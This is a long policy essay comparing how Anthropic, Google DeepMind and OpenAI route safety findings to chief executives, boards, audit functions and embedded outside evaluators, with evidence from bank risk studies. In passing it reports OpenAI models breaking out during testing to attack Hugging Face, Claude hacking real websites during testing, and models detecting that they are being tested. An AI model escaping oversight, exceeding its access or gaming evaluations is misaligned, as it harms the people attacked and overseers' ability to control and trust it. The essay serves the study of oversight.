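| Approve the report and decide what to develop or release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
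| Receive the decision, the report and the staff's comments | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some directors |

The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". On a plain reading, a release needs the officer's consent, which is more power than Dickins had at Bomber Command, where he could only advise Harris. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can remove him, whom he reports to, or how a disagreement between him and the chief executive would be settled. If Amodei controls the appointment, an officer who refused to approve a model might delay it only until Amodei replaced him.

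The officer also has powers that no wartime section head had. He checks whether safety work gets enough resources, reviews major contracts and decides what the policy means when it is unclear.

Larnder wanted a report for a senior officer to include comments from every branch it concerned, and Anthropic sends its staff's criticisms up with the risk report. The company must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July it had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report a breach of the policy to an executive who does not work under the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. A specialist whose warning is ignored can therefore tell someone else. But the board normally learns of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it.

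### Thresholds and the people who apply them

An officer can refuse more easily if he can point to a fixed rule, and Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

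Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example when it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In most other cases the chief executive and the officer have to judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

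The policy still contains thresholds, but applying them also takes judgement. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to produce further acceleration.

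Anthropic explains "doubled" with the example of a normal year in which developers get three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic decided that its models do not cross the threshold if they only keep progress at its usual speed. Suppose human researchers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, but they are running out of easy ideas and without AI would now achieve only a threefold gain, which is half the normal speed. With AI's help they still achieve a ninefold gain. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason was that progress might well continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a dramatic acceleration.

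That is a sensible reason, but the revision took effect a week before 15 July, the assessment date for the company's models in the August risk report. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later that month Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Techkoll's Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

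None of this shows that Anthropic revised the threshold to get a model past it. But the chief executive and the officer apply the policy and also propose changes to it, which the board has to approve. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would alter the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects the companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds had missed.

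### The release of Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ in their level of safeguards. The company says the Fable models are for general use and have extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore had to decide who should get which form, as well as whether to release the model at all.

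Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results and safeguards, with the model. Two days later the company corrected it, and the changes included a revised account of the safeguards on using the model to develop AI.

The risk report that covered Mythos 5 did not appear until August. Anthropic publishes these reports on a separate schedule from its launches, so the four steps don't have to take place before each launch. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis, but a system card is enough. The policy sets out no separate sequence of approvals for the launch itself, beyond the officer's general duty to approve deployments. The next model, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable yet, also came out before a risk report had covered it. It was released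 on 1 September, and the August report described the position in mid-July.

The August report also disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3. A chief executive who controlled only releases would have had no say over Model 2. Anthropic's policy also covers development, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review held before staff start using a model.

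In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that behave in ways their developers don't intend. The estimate rose from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but a "low" risk did not oblige anyone to stop.

Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, and included that review in the report. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared one of his worries, that developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the same part of the report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing and asked only for small changes. METR had also reviewed part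 of the February report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. These outside reviewers could examine the reasoning that the chief executive and the officer had approved, but Mythos 5 had been on sale for months when METR published its views on the August report.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April, added lower levels so that the company can spot less extreme risks sooner. The main control, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, is that an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before broad deployment.

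Google has described three bodies that take part in such decisions. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). The Responsibility and Safety Council monitors new risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and puts safeguards into effect (Google DeepMind, 2025). The AGI Futures Council, which supplements the launch reviews, consists of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

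Google's update describes what the Launch Review forum does, but not who its members are, whom it answers to, or whether Google DeepMind's chief executive sits on it or can overrule it. The laboratory's description of the Responsibility and Safety Council omits the same details. When Google DeepMind wrote about Gemini 3 in December 2025, it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers, but did not identify the people who had weighed their results and approved the release. These accounts do not show whether the chief executive or a committee makes the final decision.

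An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin". It also criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says safe development needs both strong internal governance and independent experts.

A council can include specialists in several risks, and a chief executive would find it harder to replace than a single adviser. But if a council approves a dangerous model, each member can blame the others, whereas Anthropic's policy makes two people responsible.

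Google also splits its reviews, with Launch Review handling the model and other forums in Google handling the applications built on it. This resembles the wartime division between producer and user, except that both sides belong to one company. Google DeepMind's chief executive can settle disputes within the laboratory, but a dispute with one of Google's product divisions may have to go to someone above him. His position is somewhat like that of an RAF commander-in-chief, who could change his own command's tactics but had to ask others for explosives.

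### What a chief executive can settle

The main argument for taking safety findings to the chief executive is that fixing a problem often hurts another department. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some questions from legitimate biologists. Safety researchers can measure the danger and engineers can build the filter, but the head of sales loses the customers. Neither a research executive nor a product head can easily impose that loss on the other, but the chief executive can.

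In October 2026, Amodei replied to criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and listed strong biological safeguards among the measures that had cost Anthropic a good deal commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

On 30 November Amodei used his authority much more widely, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A head of safety under a research executive might have held up one model, but could hardly have announced such a policy for the whole company. However, the pause came after weeks of public criticism, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff had asked for it. It also applied to general release, so it would not by itself have stopped Anthropic's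 staff from using a model like Model 2.

But a chief executive can only fix a problem that somebody has noticed. Amodei had the authority to order Anthropic's biological filters switched on at any time, yet they were missing for 11 months from the platforms on which contractors rated Claude's answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

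Mowshowitz raises a similar case from Anthropic's testing. Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the summer's events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Blackett made much the same complaint about military staffs. Reporting directly to the top is of little use unless the people below have the time and records to discover what is going wrong.

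### Pressure, time and the choice of adviser

The chief executive is responsible for both safety and revenue. This lets him weigh one against the other, but it is also the main objection to letting him decide. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and each delay could drive away customers and investors. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post from December 2025, argued that fundraising and competition influenced Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety procedures did. It found no clear account of how the company would ever decide to stop building larger models.

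In his reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, but described Calvin's points about computing power and research spending as ordinary business. He also argued that the company's costly choices in favour of safety far outweighed the items on the list. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, thinks both it and OpenAI have so far made what seem to be good decisions about which models to release.

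Amodei's strategy also makes it harder to argue for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards responsible practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, falling behind reduces safety as well as revenue. An adviser who wants to hold back a model must then show that its dangers outweigh the loss of influence, which nobody can measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) attacked this position, accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

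A chief executive also has little time. The August risk report was 186 pages long, so reading it once at two minutes a page would take more than six hours, not counting the staff's comments or the evidence behind it. Amodei may well have read it all, but a chief executive will usually depend on somebody's summary. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious person to write one, but Kaplan, who held that post, was also chief science officer and so had his own stake in the research that produced the models.

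The officer's approval is meant to be a second check, but its value depends on how independent he is. Suppose he and the chief executive would each wrongly approve one unsafe model in five. If they judge independently, they will both approve only one unsafe model in 25, or 4 per cent. If the officer always follows the chief executive, the figure is 20 per cent, the same as with no officer. If he defers half the time and otherwise judges for himself, it is 12 per cent. Two people who founded a company together and share a theory about how to make AI safe may be quite close to this last case, even if neither ever pressures the other.

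Kaplan's standing as a co-founder and well-known scientist helps, though. In Dyson's comparison, he is more like Blackett than Dickins, and his resignation over a release would be very damaging to Anthropic. A less prominent successor would have the same duties under the policy but much less power to insist.

In its policy, Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate research, developers across the industry should restrict what employees can do with their internal models, "up to and including the company's CEO". Whoever enforced such a restriction would have to be able to refuse the chief executive's order without losing their job, so the chief executive's own adviser would be badly placed to do it.

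## Safety work that reports to the board or to outsiders

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so safety staff who report to the board can be heard without his agreement. Outside evaluators work for another organisation, so he cannot dismiss them. But most directors have other work, and outsiders see only what the company shows them. Someone inside the company still has to notice a problem and report it, or give outsiders enough access to find it.

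### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the leaders of the Superalignment team left. Sam Altman was one of the committee's first four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

That September OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. He served with Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.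 Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that these concerns covered the whole range of safety and security problems that arise when very many people use AI, as well as threats to humanity's existence.

The committee's powers gained firmer legal backing in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out nearly the same terms for the committee:

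- It belongs to the Foundation and not to the company.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive about safety.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has met the company's own standards.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

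The power to halt a model that has met the standards is especially useful because, if managers repeated a test until a model passed, the committee could ask about the earlier failures and still refuse. The California memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, so Altman cannot quietly abolish the committee as he might reorganise an internal team.

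Kolter has a university career outside the company, which gives him some of the independence that Dyson admired in Blackett. The rest of the Foundation's board is less independent of the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. These nine must set aside the shareholders' interests when they discuss safety but consider them in almost every other discussion.

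Paul Christiano, the second director who serves only the Foundation, joined its board and the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded a research organisation, and advised the US government on testing advanced models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He can question a technical briefing in detail, and his public statement makes it harder to present his membership as approval of what OpenAI is doing.

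### Two delays and one attack

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman about how the committee had used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the release. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

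The requests for information may have mattered as much as the formal delays. A committee can ask for more data if it finds the existing data unconvincing, which is a lower bar than deciding that a model is too dangerous to release. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or what worried it, so they can't judge whether it caught serious dangers or incomplete paperwork. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra that September is not clearly a third case, because OpenAI attributed it to internal tests.

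In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out during testing, before there was any release for the committee to delay. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the models and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server. The company repaired the weakness and resumed its tests of hacking ability on 7 July, after which the models attacked Hugging Face.

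The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have ordered the tests to stop. But it had only ten days between the first warning and the decision to resume, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told it what was happening. A right to halt dangerous work does little good unless employees know which incidents they must report to the committee and how quickly. The staff who saw the activity in June did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they may not have thought it worth interrupting a director for either.

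Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members serve part-time and rely on briefings from the managers whose work they oversee. When Lord Cherwell doubted the RAF's claims about its bombing, he could have a civil servant examine the photographs. Kolter and his colleagues would need somebody similar to check, for example, whether a briefing had left out tests that went badly.

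OpenAI's agreement with California would allow the Foundation's directors to have a staff. The company must give the Foundation the employees and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety, while the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". If most directors see the Foundation that way, they may never ask for the staff.

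### What Anthropic tells its board and Trust

Anthropic's board has a smaller part in decisions about particular models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the risk report and the staff's comments only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided. As Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, its trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. The company must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change it.

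The trustees therefore learn a good deal but can do little about any one model. If a risk report alarmed them, they could press the directors to act and could eventually choose different directors, but the model would probably be on sale in the meantime. This may be a reasonable role for trustees who do not work on AI every day, because they can better judge whether directors take safety seriously than whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough.

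The trustees' independence is also limited, because Anthropic's 2023 arrangement allowed a sufficiently large majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders would find that difficult to do unnoticed, but trustees who expected to block something very profitable would have to consider the possibility.

### An internal audit function

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), the policy researcher Jonas Schuett recommended that each company have a team of employees who check whether its methods of managing risk are adequate and effective. The team would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board, which would give directors their own source of information.

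Many large companies already organise their controls this way. The people who make a product manage its risks from day to day. Risk specialists advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine both groups' work and tell the board whether it can rely on them. In an AI company, the training staff would build a model and the safety staff would test it. The auditors would check whether the safety staff had run the tests they said they had, on the right version of the model, and whether anyone had acted on the results. Schuett suggested that auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

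Some of this work would require patience but not knowledge of how to train a model. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but acknowledged that it did not run this software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have looked for such gaps by taking a random sample of tests and asking for the monitoring record of each. If one test in ten had no monitoring, a sample of 30 would include at least one unmonitored test 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The same kind of check might have revealed in much less than 11 months that Anthropic's biological filters were missing from its contractors' platforms.

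The objections to the proposal are mostly practical. Audits cost money and take up the time of engineers who must find records and explain them. Schuett accepted that an audit function would add friction. At a company that releases a model every few weeks, managers will notice the expense and lost time immediately, but they won't see the accidents that audits prevent.

Expertise is a harder problem, because an auditor can establish that a test took place but may not recognise that it was a bad test. A model might behave well because it has detected the test, for example, and few people can tell when this has happened. Those are the people a company most wants on its own safety team. Schuett acknowledged that the value of an audit depends on whether the auditors can identify bad practices. He also warned that senior managers could capture the audit function. This would be easier if the auditors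 did not understand the work and had to accept the managers' account of it.

Distance from the work makes this worse. An auditor who visits a team twice a year sees its written procedures, but not the shortcuts it takes the night before a launch. The scientists at Fighter Command apparently did worse work after moving only a few miles from the headquarters. Moving the auditors into the research teams would help them notice more, but they would come to share the teams' assumptions and deadlines.

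These are objections to replacing safety researchers with auditors, which Schuett did not propose. A director could reasonably ask researchers whether a model is dangerous and ask auditors whether the researchers had the access, time and computing power to find out.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have had this problem for longer than AI companies, and there are enough banks to compare. A bank's chief risk officer watches for lending and trading that could lead to very large losses. The staff who do the lending and trading earn the bank's profits in the meantime, so the officer often has to warn against something that is making money.

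In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid measured US banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or somebody else.

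This is the closest thing to a direct test of the reporting line. But the same study found that the usual marks of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to results or associated with worse ones. This is likely because directors who served shareholders faithfully before the crisis had encouraged profitable risks. An AI company's board might do the same. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, a condition meant to prevent this, but nobody can check what a director is thinking about.

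Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used a broader measure in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They followed just over 70 large US banking groups from 1995 to 2010 and scored the strength and independence of each group's risk management every year. The score included whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. During the crisis, groups that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns, and less exposure to rare but very large losses.

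Much of that score measures the officer's standing. Dickins, five ranks below Harris at Bomber Command, would have scored badly despite his direct access. The study suggests that a company should ask what its head of safety earns and whether she sits with the senior executives, as well as whom she reports to.

Neither study can show that the reporting structure caused the better results, because cautious banks may be more likely to choose that structure. The invented figures below show how much this could affect the results. In this example, a cautious bank loses 20 per cent of its value in a crisis and any other bank loses 40 per cent, whoever its risk officer reports to.

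| | Risk officer reports to the board | Risk officer reports to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious banks | 30 | 20 |
| Other banks | 10 | 40 |
| Average loss | 25 per cent | 33 per cent |

In this example, the banks where the officer reports to the board lose eight percentage points less on average, even though the reporting line has no effect. An incautious bank that copied the structure would still lose 40 per cent.

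Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over many years, so they could allow for lasting differences between banks, but this does not remove the problem entirely. A bank that appoints a more cautious chief executive may strengthen its risk department and reduce its risky lending in the same year, and the stronger department may not have caused the reduction.

A later study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that risk officers could even do harm. It covered large US banks over roughly the same period. After banks appointed chief risk officers, they tended to hold more of the new and complicated financial contracts that later proved dangerous. The sociologists suggested that the officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given risk, and that trading managers watched themselves less closely once someone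 else was responsible for safety.

That study is more about whether the post exists than whom it reports to, so it does not directly contradict Aebi and his colleagues. But it points to a danger for AI companies. An engineer who knows that a board committee will review a model may feel less need to stop and report something odd, even though the committee will hear about it only if he reports it.

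No one can yet do a similar study of AI developers. Only a handful build the most advanced models, they change their structures often, and they have not all gone through the same disaster at the same time. The bank studies make it more plausible that reporting directly to the board helps, but they give no good estimate of how much it would help at a company like OpenAI.

### METR inside Anthropic

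In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. These embedded assessors would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. In the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

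Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, made the case for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually received a model shortly before its release. They could not see what it had done when the company's own staff used it, or whether the company had monitored it properly. By then the model might also be able to detect that it was being tested. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack is a strong example.

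On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR would see the evidence and tell the public its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto these conclusions, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported, but it can require narrow redactions.

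METR's next report showed how much a redaction can matter. From August to the end of October, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result.

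METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The missing evidence matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether AI has helped to double the speed of progress. METR's main measure put the increase at 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for the tests than its competitors' models. Without the underlying evidence, readers have little basis for choosing between these explanations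 and must largely trust METR's judgement.

METR could at least tell them that this had happened, so its readers know that something is missing and how important METR thought it was. Under Larnder's rules at Coastal Command, outsiders would not have known about such a gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered its tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders can compare such statements from one report to the next and ask why if they become less reassuring.

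METR is only partly independent. Anthropic did not pay it for the November study, but did give it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would have to withdraw. He also objects that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given.

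The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor home. Ending it openly would be embarrassing, especially just before a sale of shares, which gives METR some protection, but less against gradual changes such as slower answers or a broader definition of sensitive information. METR's staff might also become more cautious to keep their access, even if nobody at Anthropic asked them to. The comparison with accountants is less convincing, because very few people outside the companies understand these models, and most of them know each other.

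### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman responded to Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on a subject agreed in advance and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

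Both pilots cover important but limited subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. They will look for this during training, in tests and in use by OpenAI's own staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce will therefore judge the tests managers rely on, which is close to what Schuett wanted an internal auditor to do.

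According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge, but he welcomes it because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations and useful subjects. He notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies had promised to work with independent evaluators.

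With fixed subjects, six people can study one question thoroughly in four months, and OpenAI can prepare the data they need. But an assessor who notices something alarming in another department may have to renegotiate her terms before she can ask about it, whereas an employee can just ask. Narrow terms of reference limited Dickins's section at Bomber Command in the same way. If OpenAI's next serious failure falls outside all four subjects, the assessors could miss it even while working in the building.

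Apollo Research obtained a useful safeguard against this when OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses access to some records, Apollo Research can say what it was unable to examine, so readers will not mistake an incomplete inquiry for a finding that nothing was wrong. OpenAI's right to ask Apollo Research to delay publication needs similar openness. A delay of a few weeks may be necessary to repair a weakness that hackers could exploit, but it could also let a model reach millions of users before anybody reads the criticism of it.

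None of the assessors can stop a release, but they can tell OpenAI's managers, and then the public, what they have found. Sending their unredacted reports to Kolter's committee as well would be a simple improvement, because the committee can halt a model but apparently has no investigators.

### Legal requirements

The European Union has gone furthest in asking AI companies to organise themselves in a particular way. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must assign clear responsibility for managing severe risks at every level of the organisation. They must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

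The code comes close to adopting Schuett's proposal. It requires companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring either the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body that the company is managing these risks properly. An internal audit function or equivalent should support that person. The code does not require safety researchers themselves to report to the board, so OpenAI could keep them under a research executive and still comply. The code also expects companies, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators.

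A company can do the minimum to meet such a code. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with the European code and a Californian law on AI safety. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older document commits the company to working with outsiders on tests, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from them. A lawyer would naturally promise less in a document that carries penalties, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI intends to do less. But regulators may have trouble enforcing commitments that appear only in the older document.

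In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A government evaluator could therefore take a warning to an authority able to act on it, and the company could not end her access over findings it disliked. The government would still have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understood the models well enough to know what to look for.
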